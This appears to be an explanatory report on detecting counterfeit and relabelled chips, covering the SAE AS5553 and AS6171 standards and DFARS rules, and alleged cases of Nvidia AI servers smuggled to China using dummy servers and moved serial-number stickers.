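Many of these tests depend on an inspector's judgement, and a full set can take several hours per chip. Researchers have therefore trained software to recognise counterfeits from photographs or electrical measurements. The main difficulty is a lack of training examples. In 2018, one public collection held 433 photographs of 113 chips. Images of the circuits inside a chip are even harder to get. According to *Potentials and Pitfalls of Applying Federated Learning in Hardware Assurance* (2026), stripping and photographing the layers takes so long that no single organisation can easily collect enough images.

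One proposed solution is federated learning, in which several companies train a shared model without showing one another their images. *FedEDAuth* (Lodge, Aklekar and colleagues, 2026) simulated 50 such participants, mainly to test a defence against saboteurs who corrupt the shared model with doctored images. The defence identified all five saboteurs in the main experiment. The remaining participants trained a model that classified 94.17% of test images correctly. It detected 95.11% of the counterfeits, and 93.25% of the images it flagged as counterfeit were correctly flagged.

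However, Lodge and colleagues made all 3,000 "counterfeits" by adding scratches, smudges and fading to photographs of ordinary chips. The images measured only 64 by 64 pixels, too small to show many of the faults that Hewett looks for under a microscope. The test images had the same kinds of artificial damage as the training images, so the model may have learned to recognise that damage. Nobody knows how it would do with a carefully remarked chip, and the Oklahoma amplifiers give reason to doubt that it would do as well.

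Even if the model did equally well on real chips, most of its alarms would be false if counterfeits were rare. The published figures imply that it wrongly flags about 6 or 7% of genuine chips. In a shipment of 10,000 chips, of which 1% were counterfeit, it would catch about 95 of the 100 fakes but also flag more than 600 genuine chips. Only about one alarm in eight would be correct. The proportion of correct alarms was far higher in the experiment because almost half of the images were fakes. The model could still reduce inspectors' work, since they would have about 700 chips to examine instead of 10,000.

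Other researchers look for unusual patterns in a chip's power use. In *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale*, Thummala, Winton and colleagues (2026) recorded the power drawn by a microcontroller, a small processor of the kind found in appliances and drones, while it encrypted data. They trained a model only on recordings of normal operation, so in principle it could detect new kinds of tampering. With the threshold set to flag 1% of normal recordings, the model flagged 93.2% of recordings made after the researchers had altered the chip's software.

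The researchers tested the method on changed software and didn't try any counterfeit or remarked chips. A commercial chip relabelled as industrial would run the same program on the same design of die, so its power use might look normal. All the recordings came from one microcontroller in one session, so the test didn't include differences between genuine chips. The model caught 99.8% of recordings with an added delay and 52.6% of those with a small error in the output, but none with a hidden command that the chip didn't run during the test. Thummala and colleagues propose the method as a step between basic electrical tests and slow forensic work. A laboratory would still have to X-ray or open the chips that the method flagged.

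## What SAE AS5553 and AS6171 require of buyers and laboratories

No single test catches every remarked chip, so someone has to decide which tests to run on a delivery and how many chips to use up in testing. SAE International, which writes technical standards for the aerospace industry, has two standards for this. AS5553 covers how a company buys and checks electronic parts, and how it reports and quarantines suspicious ones. AS6171 covers how a laboratory tests the parts.

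SAE issued AS5553 in April 2009, and the US Defense Department adopted it four months later, according to ERAI's *Newly Revised Counterfeit Avoidance Standard SAE AS5553 B along with SAE ARP6328*. The latest revision is SAE International's *AS5553E Counterfeit Electrical, Electronic, and Electromechanical (EEE) Parts* (2025). It applies to organisations that buy parts and build them into equipment, such as manufacturers, contract assemblers and repair firms, and they are expected to pass the requirements down to their suppliers. How much checking they do depends on how critical the equipment is. An earlier revision, SAE International's *AS5553A Fraudulent/Counterfeit Electronic Parts* (2013), listed the basic duties, including buying from reliable sources, keeping control of suspect parts and warning other potential users about them.

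SAE International's *Test Methods Standard; General Requirements, Suspect/Counterfeit, Electrical, Electronic, and Electromechanical Parts* (2018), known as AS6171A, is the current general document for AS6171. It applies once a buyer has decided to use parts without a known history, or has another reason to worry about them. It doesn't apply to parts from a trustworthy authorised supplier with records going back to the maker.

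SAE International has two related standards for sellers. Independent distributors follow *AS6081A Counterfeit Electrical, Electronic, and Electromechanical (EEE) Parts* (2023), which covers choosing sources, controlling suspect parts and reporting them. Authorised distributors follow *AS6496A Counterfeit Electronic, Electrical and Electromechanical Parts* (2024), most of which doesn't apply when a company acts as a broker.

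### From a risk score to a list of tests

Under AS6171, the buyer first scores how much a counterfeit would matter and how likely the supplier is to deliver one. CALCE's *Counterfeit Mitigation* (2017), a presentation from a University of Maryland research centre, explains the method as it stood in the first edition. The buyer adds up points for the product, the component and the supplier. A product gets 70 points if its failure could kill someone or destroy an aircraft, and 10 if failure would only mean an unscheduled repair. The component's points depend on how its complete failure would affect the product. An unauthorised supplier always adds some risk, though less if it has a good record. The buyer then adjusts the total for factors such as a backup system, an obsolete part or earlier problem reports.

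| Risk tier | Score | Target chance of detecting each defect |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | 0–70 | 35% |
| Low | 71–110 | 50% |
| Moderate | 111–150 | 65% |
| High | 151–170 | 80% |
| Critical | Over 170 | 90% |

The product and component points measure how serious a failure would be, not the chance that the part is fake. The same tray of chips from a broker would therefore get more testing for use in a missile than in an office printer.

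The tier guides the choice of tests. All of CALCE's example sequences for complex chips, even at the lowest tier, include a visual inspection of the whole delivery and an ordinary X-ray. Higher tiers add material analysis, opening the package and more electrical tests. If the buyer doesn't specify a tier, the minimum is a moderate-risk sequence, according to the *AS6171 Working Document* (2023), a checklist from the laboratory accreditor PJLA. The laboratory does the cheap, effective tests first. If it finds a suspect part, it stops testing and tells the customer, who can reject the delivery or pay for more evidence.

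Most tests use only a sample. For a delivery of more than 200 parts, CALCE gives these minimums:

- General visual inspection covers every part.
- Detailed visual inspection covers 119 parts, and electrical tests cover 116.
- X-ray imaging and acoustic microscopy each cover 45.
- Tests for remarking and resurfacing cover three, as do measuring the part, analysing the metal on its contacts and opening the package.

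The laboratory can use the same three parts for several destructive tests. Smaller deliveries have their own sampling plan. In either case, the delivery fails if even one part is suspect.

### What "defect coverage" means

A laboratory following AS6171 also has to report what its tests could have missed. SAE International's *AS6171/1 Suspect/Counterfeit Test Evaluation Method* (2016) defines the measure it uses, called counterfeit defect coverage. A defect here is any sign of counterfeiting, such as sanding marks or the wrong die. For each defect, the laboratory combines the chances that its tests would detect it. The coverage is the average of these combined chances over all the defects.

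Suppose, with invented figures, that a solvent test detects 60% of false coatings and an acoustic microscope detects 50%. If the tests are independent, both miss 40% × 50% = 20% of the coatings, so at least one test detects the other 80%.

AS6171 appears to use the same formula, judging by CALCE's examples. Several defects in them have a 2.5% chance of detection and others have 4.9%, which two independent tests at 2.5% would give. The examples also include 46.9%, which independent tests at 15% and 37.5% would give.

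But different tests often miss the same chips. The coated chips that the solvent misses probably come from more careful counterfeiters, who may also have sanded off more of the old text and left less for the microscope to find. Of 100 coated chips, the solvent would still catch 60. If the microscope caught only a quarter of the other 40, the total would be 70, not 80, and if it caught none of them, the total would stay at 60. The formula would be too pessimistic only if the microscope were better at catching the chips that the solvent missed than at catching coated chips in general.

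The average can hide a complete gap. The table adds two more defects to the example, again with invented figures.

| Defect | Solvent test | Acoustic microscope | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| False coating | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Wrong die | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| False temperature grade | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average coverage | | | 0.5 |

The average meets the 50% target for a low-risk part, even though neither test can detect a false temperature grade. AS6171 therefore requires laboratories to list the "not-covered" defects, which their tests can't detect, and the "under-covered" defects, whose chance of detection is below the target.

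CALCE's real low-risk example has the same weakness. Its six tests are two visual inspections, checks for remarking and resurfacing, an analysis of the metal on the contacts, and an X-ray. Their average coverage is 54.3%. The general visual inspection provides 17.6 percentage points, the detailed one adds 23.7, and the X-ray adds about 10. The checks for remarking and resurfacing together add only 1.2 points, because they help with few defects and the average gives every defect equal weight.

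Even with all six tests, 14 defects have no coverage and another 16 fall below the 50% target. One of the 14 is an incorrect temperature profile, so these tests could miss a commercial-grade chip relabelled as industrial-grade if the relabelling left no visible trace. The chance of detecting a wrong die is 37.5%. Coverage is 52% for remarked chips as a group, but less than 5% for cloned chips and 1.4% for overproduced ones.

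So 54.3% isn't the chance of catching a counterfeit, because that depends on what is wrong with the chip. A laboratory has several chances to catch a badly sanded chip with the wrong die, but may have none to catch a chip whose only fault is its grade. The figures for individual tests are a consensus that the SAE committee collected, so the result also depends on its members' judgement.

### Visual inspection and large accelerator modules

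The most relevant part of AS6171 for remarking is SAE International's *AS6171/2A Techniques for Suspect/Counterfeit EEE Parts Detection by External Visual Inspection* (2017). It contains six methods:

- Method A is general visual inspection, sample selection and handling.
- Method B is detailed visual inspection, including weighing the part.
- Method C tests for remarking.
- Method D tests for resurfacing.
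- Method E measures the part's dimensions.
- Method F examines the surface texture with an electron microscope.

The document mainly covers microcircuits, multi-chip modules (several dies in one package), hybrids (dies combined with other small components) and components with metal leads. It can serve as a guide for anything else, but somebody has to develop and document extra inspections.

An AI accelerator falls partly within this scope. The package at its centre usually holds a processor and several stacks of memory, so it can reasonably be called a multi-chip module. But data centres normally buy accelerators already mounted on a circuit board with power components, connectors and often a heat sink. Someone could put a genuine package on the wrong board, or swap the boards' labels, and an inspector who examined only the package would find nothing wrong. According to CALCE, SAE was still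 forming a group to write test methods for assemblies in 2017.

Some of the methods also work poorly on accelerators. Tests for resurfacing mainly look for sanding or a coating on plastic, whereas the top of a large accelerator package is often bare silicon or metal. Destroying three parts is reasonable with a tray of cheap chips but not with accelerators that cost tens of thousands of dollars each. A laboratory would do better to run the accelerator and measure its performance, which is hard to fake.

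### How defence contracts make the standards binding

SAE's standards are voluntary unless a contract or regulation requires them. For American defence contractors, the requirement comes from the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), the Defense Department's purchasing rules. Congress ordered rules on counterfeit parts in a law passed weeks after the Senate hearing of November 2011.

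DFARS's *Sources of Electronic Parts* (2023) is a contract clause that governs where contractors buy electronic parts. They must first try the maker, its authorised suppliers, or sellers that get the parts only from those two. If the part is out of production and none of them has it in stock, the contractor can use a supplier it has approved itself, but must vet that supplier against established industry standards and take responsibility for the parts. A contractor that has to buy elsewhere, or can't confirm that a part is unused, must notify the government and have the part tested to "existing applicable industry standards".

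The clause refers contractors to standards that the Defense Department has adopted, without naming AS5553 or AS6171. The department says it generally checks whether contractors use such standards when it reviews their purchasing systems. A contractor could follow a different recognised standard, but would have to defend that choice to the reviewers.

DFARS's *Contractor Counterfeit Electronic Part Detection and Avoidance System* (2023) sets stricter rules for contractors subject to federal cost accounting standards. They need a system that covers 12 areas, including training, testing, tracking parts and managing obsolete ones. They must report suspected counterfeits to the government and to the Government-Industry Data Exchange Program's warning database. They can't return suspect parts to the seller unless the parts prove authentic, so the seller can't resell them. If the system isn't good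 enough, the Defense Department can withhold payments or refuse to cover the cost of replacing counterfeits.

DFARS's *246.870-3 Contract clauses* excludes the stricter clause from contracts set aside for small businesses, though the clause on sources still applies. But a small firm subcontracting to a larger company can come under the stricter clause, because the larger company has to pass it on.

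The government's overhaul of its purchasing regulations kept the counterfeit-parts policy and both clauses. Officials have used the replacement text, in DoD's *Class Deviation*, since February 1, 2026.

### Have the standards reduced counterfeiting?

There seems to be no good evidence on whether AS5553 and its companion standards have reduced the number of counterfeits that companies receive. ERAI wrote in 2016 that the standards had changed "nearly every aspect" of how companies buy, sell and use components. That may be right, but it is a claim about companies' practices.

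ERAI's roughly steady counts don't show whether the standards work, because better standards should reduce the number of counterfeits that buyers accept but also lead to more testing and reporting, which would raise the count. In a more useful study, investigators would go undercover, as GAO's did to buy parts, but would offer known counterfeits to contractors and laboratories and count how many are caught.

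The standards address some known tricks. Rogelio Vasquez gave a customer a laboratory report without the results that would have exposed his chips. AS6171 requires the laboratory to report every test it performs and to include subcontractors' original data unchanged. L-3's distributor let the seller choose which memory chips to test. AS6171 requires the laboratory to record how it chose its samples. A dishonest seller could still forge the whole report, so the buyer should get it directly from the laboratory.

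Companies that have to pay for the tests may object to the expense, and CALCE concedes that running all of them would be impractical for many uses and could cost too much. SAE's answer is to spend the most on critical parts. For parts below the critical tier, AS6171/1 lets the laboratory look for the test sequence with the best coverage for a given budget and time. This is sensible, but it means accepting that some counterfeits will get through.

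Sampling is a more serious problem. If a few fakes are mixed into a delivery of genuine chips, a test on three parts will probably miss them. AS6171 reduces this risk by defining a lot as parts from one shipment with the same lot or date code, and having someone look at every part. The laboratory can also choose odd-looking parts for testing. But matching false codes can hide the mix, and in CALCE's example the visual inspection of the whole delivery had only 17.6% coverage.

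Two laboratories can also reach different conclusions about the same chips. One may have a genuine chip for comparison while the other has only a datasheet, and they may judge differently whether a scratch is suspicious. AS6171 is meant to make results more consistent through staff training and certification. Laboratories must also show that they can identify known counterfeits, either through proficiency tests or by comparing results with other laboratories, and their reports must explain what they compared the chips with. Another source of disagreement may have ended in 2023, when AS6081 replaced its own test methods with those in AS6171, according to Sourcehere's *AS6081 Fraudulent/Counterfeit Electronic Parts*. These measures are reasonable, but there seem to be no public figures, of the kind that exist for people reading restored gun numbers, on how often accredited laboratories still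 disagree.

### Authentic parts in the wrong place

The scope of SAE's AS6171A includes the sentence "No amount of testing can confirm an item as authentic". Confirmation would take an unbroken chain of custody back to the maker, so tests are a substitute for missing records.

Those records trace a part only as far as its buyer. DFARS requires contractors to be able to track parts from the original maker until the government accepts the finished product. An export inspector needs to know what happened to a part after its sale, which is outside the purpose of the counterfeit rules.

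DFARS includes a false serial number in its definition of a counterfeit part, so a genuine accelerator carrying another one's number could count as counterfeit if somebody sold it to the Defense Department. The laboratory's AS6171 certificate records serial numbers if they are known, but checking them against an owner's declared inventory is a separate job. An accelerator that its owner declared in Malaysia but secretly sent to China could pass every AS6171 test, because it would be authentic.

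## How AI servers were relabelled in the smuggling cases

US prosecutors say authentic accelerators reached the wrong country on a very large scale through the server maker Super Micro Computer. Their indictment, unsealed on March 19, 2026, named three men. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded the company in 1993 and sat on its board, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was a broker who worked for the company as a contractor. Nearly everything publicly known about the scheme comes from the prosecutors, and no jury has heard the evidence yet.

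### The buyer on paper

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, Liaw and Chang worked closely with brokers whose customers were in China. They had executives at a Southeast Asian company, called Company-1 in the indictment, order servers as if for the company's own use. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the US and shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan. From there they went to Company-1, and a logistics company then repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China.

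The scheme began around October 2023, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, and the restricted accelerators included Nvidia's H100, H200 and B200. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. In March, the prosecutors said at least $510 million worth reached China between late April and mid-May 2025, but gave no figure for other periods. They have since put the total diverted at about $2.5 billion.

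Orders of this size worried Super Micro's compliance staff, who put shipments on hold and started audits. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, a summary of the indictment, describes how Liaw and Chang allegedly got around these checks. The two men worked to have the holds lifted. Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor, helped manage access during audits, and helped produce false leases to show that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying. The leases suggest that someone in compliance had asked where the servers would be installed.

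### The August count

*Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Super Micro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers in an August 2025 audit. Prosecutors say the inspectors saw dummy servers and that the real machines had already gone to China. The Justice Department has published photographs of some of the dummies in a warehouse that Company-1 rented. EconoTimes adds that, according to the indictment, one auditor was away at the time, staying with a buyer in Southeast Asia.

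Nobody expects a server in storage to be running, so a dummy server in a warehouse only had to look right from the outside.

Even an honest count of 2,107 servers might have left most of the purchases unaccounted for. Focus Taiwan's *Three detained over alleged smuggling of Nvidia chips to Hong Kong* reports that prosecutors in a different case valued Super Micro AI servers at about $312,500 each. At that price, 2,107 servers would be worth about $660 million, roughly a quarter of the value of Company-1's purchases. The comparison is rough because prices vary a lot between models and the audit may not have been meant to cover every order.

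### The stickers and the cameras

The US Commerce Department planned the next inspection, a post-shipment verification, which is a visit to check that exported goods are where the exporter said they would be. On December 18, 2025, which EconoTimes reported was the day before the inspection, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker working in the warehouse.

The Justice Department says that the two men unboxed dummy servers and used a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial-number stickers on both the boxes and the dummies. They then packed the dummies in Super Micro's boxes. Some of the dummies had already been displayed in August. The relabelling suggests that the men expected Commerce's inspectors to read serial numbers as well as count machines, although they may simply have had to match a different list of servers.

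It isn't certain where the stickers came from. The Justice Department didn't specify in its announcement, but eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers* reports that the men took them from genuine server boxes as well as from dummies. That would fit the allegation that the real servers left in unmarked boxes, since their original boxes could have stayed behind with the labels still on them. If eWeek is right, this was a label transfer. If the men also used newly printed stickers, some of the numbers may have been clones of numbers still on the machines in China.

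The recording is valuable evidence because a successful transfer leaves little trace once the sticker, the box and the inspector's list match, and the cameras caught the moment before they did. The Justice Department released two stills with Sun and the other broker circled in white, but didn't explain in its announcement who owned the cameras or when investigators obtained the footage. The recording exposed the relabelling, but it may not have been what first made investigators suspect the scheme.

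It is also unclear from the announcement whether the dummies fooled the Commerce Department. Sun is accused of making false statements to one of the department's officers during the visit. According to EconoTimes, he allegedly answered questions while posing as an assistant at a law firm representing the buyer.

### What Sun admitted and Liaw denies

Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026, according to Reuters. EconoTimes refers to a plea agreement of November 12, but he must have entered the plea earlier, because both Reuters and Constantin had reported it by October 10. He admitted four conspiracies: to violate export controls, to smuggle goods, to defraud the United States and to obstruct justice. The obstruction count wasn't among the charges announced in March.

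A defendant who pleads guilty to conspiracy admits agreeing with others to commit the crime, but not necessarily every detail in the indictment. It is unclear from news reports of Sun's plea whether he admitted moving the stickers. His plea doesn't prove anything against the other defendants, but his plea agreement requires him to give information and testify if prosecutors ask. He is under home detention in New York, and his sentencing is set for September 8, 2027.

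Liaw has pleaded not guilty. *Supermicro co-founder's US trial delayed after company receives subpoena* (Rubenfeld, June 2026) reported that the trial had moved to March 2027 because Super Micro's response to a grand jury subpoena might produce documents that Liaw's lawyers needed. EconoTimes wrote in December that Liaw was due in court on May 3, 2027, which could mean a further delay or a separate hearing. Chang has never appeared in court, and prosecutors say he lives in Taiwan.

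On December 8, 2026, prosecutors replaced the indictment with a new one, announced in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). The new indictment keeps Liaw and Chang as defendants and adds Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese executive, according to Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026). Prosecutors say Shao paid for servers for Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, and its customers, and coordinated shipments to China. They also say the buyers included a technology conglomerate with ties to the Chinese military.

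Prosecutors haven't charged Super Micro or Nvidia. *The DOJ Widens Nvidia Case By Charging Ex Super Micro Employees* (Ehsan, 2026) reports Super Micro's reply that it blocked Megaspeed in February 2025 and never had it as a customer or end user. Ehsan points out that this addresses direct sales to Megaspeed but doesn't explain how servers could have left through an intermediary. Nvidia stopped sales to Megaspeed in June 2025, four months after Super Micro says it blocked the company.

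### Operation Gatekeeper and the SANDKYAN label

In an earlier case, smugglers used labels to hide what the goods were. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* describes Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation made public in December 2025. Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company Hao Global had pleaded guilty that October to smuggling and unlawful exports. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. The network tried to obtain about 7,000 accelerators, according to The Wire China, a news magazine that examined the court papers.

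At first, Hsu could get the goods without false product labels by lying about who they were for. He bought from the computer maker Lenovo, which the court papers don't accuse of taking part. The first order was for 60 baseboards, circuit boards that each connect up to eight accelerators, at a total of $10.8 million. Hsu told Lenovo that the user was in the US, but the real buyer was in Shenzhen. A courier took the boards from North Carolina to New York and flew them to Singapore and then Hong Kong.

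His second order was for 300 baseboards at $55.6 million, this time supposedly for an AI company in Thailand. In February 2025, agents from BIS, the export-control agency, detained the first shipment as it was being exported through Atlanta.

Hsu then began using a network of warehouses around New York City. Prosecutors allege that workers there opened the boxes and relabelled the Nvidia goods as "SANDKYAN", the name of a company that doesn't exist. Fanyue "Tom" Gong, who ran a small IT business in New York, allegedly directed the workers through a group chat with 20 to 30 members. Investigators found five shipments handled this way.

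The Justice Department says the workers removed Nvidia's labels, while The Wire China says Gong told them to cover the labels and barcodes with new ones. Both accounts could be true of different boards. Covered labels would be much more useful to an examiner, because the originals might still be readable underneath, like the old text on a blacktopped chip.

The paperwork matched the new labels and, according to the Justice Department, described the goods as generic computer parts. The Wire China reports that it called them "adapters" and that they went to Canada, and from there probably to China. A customs officer who compared the label on the box with the declaration would have found nothing wrong, but one who opened the box and knew what an accelerator baseboard looks like would have had a good chance of spotting the lie, because the board itself hadn't changed.

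Gong's workers allegedly relabelled boards that cost about $180,000 each to look like goods that wouldn't concern export officers, whereas chip counterfeiters usually print false markings to make cheap parts look valuable.

The scheme failed because agents received a tip in early May 2025 about pallets of Nvidia accelerators in a New Jersey warehouse that were bound for China. BIS sent an undercover agent to talk to the workers, and agents then quietly removed the goods. The smugglers thought they had been robbed. A person linked to the Hong Kong logistics company behind the second order offered the undercover agent a $1 million ransom, but wanted a team to inspect the goods first.

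Prosecutors say Benlin Yuan, who headed the American subsidiary of a Beijing IT company, organised the team of inspectors. While agents watched on cameras, the inspectors opened the SANDKYAN boxes and compared the contents with photographs showing Nvidia labels. They were satisfied, and an associate wired the $1 million to a government-controlled account. When the smugglers came with three trucks to collect the goods, agents detained the shipment.

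So the buyers' own inspectors could identify the falsely labelled boards just by comparing them with photographs. The relabelling only had to work on people who didn't look inside or wouldn't recognise the boards.

The SANDKYAN labels hid the class identity of Gong's boards, which a correct Nvidia label would have revealed. Covering the barcodes also hid the unit identity, but this was probably incidental, since a customs officer has no list of which serial numbers should be in the box. The Commerce officers visiting Company-1 were checking on particular servers, so Sun and his colleague needed the expected serial numbers to be visible, and they allegedly attached them to dummies.

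### Taiwan, where nobody reported a false label

On August 24, 2026, prosecutors in the Taiwanese port city of Keelung announced charges involving 130 Super Micro servers with Nvidia's B300 accelerators. According to Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026), buyers of these servers had to be on an Nvidia whitelist, document the end user and promise not to resell them. For orders of more than eight servers, staff from Nvidia and Super Micro also had to visit the site and check how the buyer planned to use them.

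Prosecutors say that two men from Flying Tiger Technology, a server sales company, got the company onto the whitelist and planned to resell the servers for profit. The stated destination was a Chief Telecom data centre that had too little electricity and bandwidth for 130 of the servers, which the defendants allegedly knew and concealed. A distribution manager at Nvidia's Taiwan office, also surnamed Chang but not the defendant in the Super Micro case, then asked Nvidia to approve the order and claimed the required verification was complete.

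If this is right, the site check failed before anyone needed a dummy. The inspection rule was sensible, and it made sense to check electricity because a site that can't power 130 servers is very unlikely to be their real destination. But the rule depended on the people who applied it to report honestly. A false statement from one manager also costs much less than thousands of replicas.

There were three transactions, of two, 64 and 64 servers. According to Associated Press' *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026), 74 servers reached China, 50 of them through Indonesia, 16 directly, and eight through Japan and then Hong Kong. The authorities stopped the other 56 in Taiwan. Some defendants allegedly set up a company in Japan or created fake websites to support the story. The head of Flying Tiger, who is still at large, made more than $21.2 million from the 74 servers,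 according to prosecutors, or about $286,000 per machine.

None of the reports mentions a changed label or serial number. The Next Web's *Nine charged in Taiwan over 130 Nvidia B300 servers bound for China* calls the alleged method "documentary rather than technical". In May, earlier in the investigation, Keelung prosecutors accused suspects of falsifying the name of the goods and the destination on an export declaration. That resembles the paperwork in Operation Gatekeeper, but there is no sign that anyone relabelled the servers to match.

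Relabelling may be fairly unusual in these schemes. EconoTimes compared five US federal prosecutions and describes changed product labels or serial-number stickers only in Operation Gatekeeper and the Super Micro case. In one of the others, a supposed property company allegedly posed as the buyer. In another, the documents listed Malaysia or Singapore as the destination at a time when exports there needed no licence. Smugglers have little reason to tamper with a machine if nobody will compare it with its documents.

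Prosecuted cases are a poor sample, though, because a false company leaves bank records and emails that investigators can find years later, while a well-executed label transfer may leave almost no evidence unless a camera records it.

### The charges

| Defendant | Charges | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Ting-Wei Sun | Conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the US and obstruct justice | Pleaded guilty in October 2026 |
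| Yih-Shyan Liaw | Conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods and defraud the US | Pleaded not guilty to the March indictment |
| Ruei-Tsang Chang | Conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods and defraud the US | Fugitive |
| Shuwei Shao | Conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods and defraud the US | Indicted in December 2026 |
| Alan Hao Hsu and Hao Global | Smuggling and unlawful export activities | Pleaded guilty in October 2025 |
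| Fanyue Gong | Conspiracy to smuggle goods | Had pleaded not guilty by early 2026 |
| Benlin Yuan | Conspiracy to violate export controls | Had pleaded not guilty by early 2026 |
| Eight people in Taiwan | Breach of trust and forgery | Indicted in August 2026 |

The most serious American charge is conspiracy to violate the Export Control Reform Act, which carries up to 20 years in prison. In the Super Micro case, the smuggling and fraud conspiracy charges each carry up to five years. Gong faces up to ten years.

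Taiwanese prosecutors instead treat the alleged scheme as a betrayal of employers and a falsification of documents. They are seeking the maximum sentence of five years for four of the defendants, including the Nvidia manager. The Associated Press counts nine defendants and Focus Taiwan counts eight, probably because the Associated Press includes a businessman whom prosecutors charged separately over false invoices that allegedly hid some of the proceeds.

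### Whether altering the number is a crime in itself

None of these charges is for altering a serial number. In the American cases, the labels are evidence of another offence, such as planning to export without a licence or to deceive the government, so prosecutors have to connect the relabelling to that offence. They don't have to show such a connection when they charge someone with the federal offence of possessing a gun with an erased serial number.

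Federal law also prohibits tampering with the identification numbers of motor vehicles, but no equivalent offence seems to exist for accelerators or computers in general. Export law does prohibit misleading the Commerce Department and acting with intent to evade the controls, so moving a sticker to deceive the department's inspectors is illegal because of its purpose. Someone who peels the sticker off their own server for reasons unrelated to exports, fraud or theft has probably committed no federal crime.

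State law can be stricter. Section 537e of California's Penal Code makes it an offence to knowingly buy, sell or possess property with a removed, covered or altered serial number, and sets a specific penalty for valuable computer chips. It would be of little use against these schemes, because the alleged relabelling took place around New York and in Southeast Asia.

The Chip Security Act, as introduced in Congress in 2025, would require a way to verify where exported accelerators are, and would require exporters to tell BIS if they learned that one had been diverted or tampered with. It would not make altering a serial number a crime. Erich Grunewald, who studies chip smuggling at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told The Wire China that he favoured a bill to reward whistleblowers, and noted that the person who reported the Gatekeeper network got nothing for it.

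A separate offence could help in a case like Gatekeeper, because agents who found relabelled accelerators in a New Jersey warehouse could make arrests without first proving where the goods were going. It would need an exception for repairers, who replace boards and labels for ordinary reasons. It would probably help much less in the Super Micro case. The defendants there already face up to 20 years on the main charge, and the hard part was finding out that the servers had gone.

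## Which identities of an AI accelerator a swap can change

The stickers that two men allegedly moved in the Southeast Asian warehouse were only the outermost identities of a server. The boards inside have their own numbers, the electronics report more numbers when the machine is switched on, and modern accelerators also hold a secret key. The inner identities are generally harder to swap but also harder to inspect. Anyone can read the label on a carton in seconds, but checking the key requires a working server.

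### Cartons, cases and boards

A carton label identifies a box, and somebody can put a different server in the box without touching the label. The label on the server's case is attached to the machine, but it is often a sticker, which people can move, replace or copy. A moved sticker may have torn edges, or leave glue or a clean patch where it used to be. A newly printed one may have the wrong typeface or a barcode that doesn't match the digits, faults that Hewett looks for on boxes of chips. None of these signs proves fraud, because repairers change cases and labels too. A good copy may leave no sign, because the original label stays undisturbed on the other machine.

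Inside the case, each accelerator has a sticker with a serial number and a barcode (NVIDIA, 2023). The baseboard that connects the accelerators has its own serial number. Each network card has a label showing its serial number and network address (NVIDIA, 2025). These stickers are no more secure than the one on the case, but there are many of them, and if a relabeller misses one, an inspector could notice the mismatch.

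### Numbers that the electronics report

A working accelerator also reports its serial number electronically. According to NVIDIA's administrators' manual, this number matches the one printed on the board. The accelerator also reports a second unique identifier that does not appear on any label and, on some systems, its slot and the serial number of its chassis.

Peeling off a sticker doesn't change any of these numbers. They are a server's closest equivalent to the hidden duplicate serial number that some gunmakers put inside a frame, and an inspector could use them the same way, by comparing the number on the outside with the one inside.

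The copy isn't always available. An inspector can request it through the server's operating system or its management controller, a small separate computer for remote maintenance. But NVIDIA warns that some servers have no such controller and that some controllers can't list the accelerators' serial numbers. In NVIDIA's sample output for a baseboard, the chassis number field is blank.

An inspector who reads the numbers off the owner's screen also has to trust the owner's software to report them correctly. The manual calls the accelerator's serial number "immutable", but the manual is meant for people who run their own machines and have no reason to deceive themselves. A false number might still conflict with the stickers or the other identifiers, or the same number might be found elsewhere.

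The accelerator's history is another clue. It records its total operating time and keeps a lifetime count of memory errors, which, according to the manual, users can't clear on the A100's generation or later ones. If the register lists an accelerator as delivered last month but its counters show two years of work, something is wrong. Laboratories that look for recycled chips have to infer age from small changes in speed, so a counter is much better evidence if the inspector can trust the reading.

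### Markings on the package and the die

The text on an accelerator's package and the markings on its die mainly identify its class, so exchanging one H100 for another from the same lot would not change them. They are useful when somebody has replaced the real processor with a weaker or dead one. The laboratory tests for sanding, false coatings and mismatched dies could then expose the substitution, but the examiner would have to remove the heat sink first. The die would be much harder to alter than the package.

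### Why gun restoration transfers poorly

Stamping a serial number into a gun deforms the metal beneath the visible characters, and etching or magnetising can reveal that deformation after the characters are gone. The server's number was only on a sticker, so these methods would reveal nothing on its case, and an examiner could find at most the outline of the missing label. Restoration might work on a case whose maker stamped the number into the metal, but it would identify only the case, and the valuable accelerators inside could have come from elsewhere.

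The second record therefore has to be another identity of the same machine. On a gun, the deformed metal repeats the erased number, but an accelerator's serial number doesn't show which chassis the accelerator belongs in. Unless the accelerator also reports the chassis number, somebody must have written down beforehand which numbers go together.

### One server and nine numbers

Existing proposals for a register mostly concern who owns each chip and where it is. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes one in which owners tell a central regulator which chips they have and where, and the entry is updated at every sale. It rates this as feasible in less than a year. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also considers a register feasible in the near term, partly because fewer than two dozen factories were making chips with features below 14 nanometres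 in 2023, so there are few starting points to watch.

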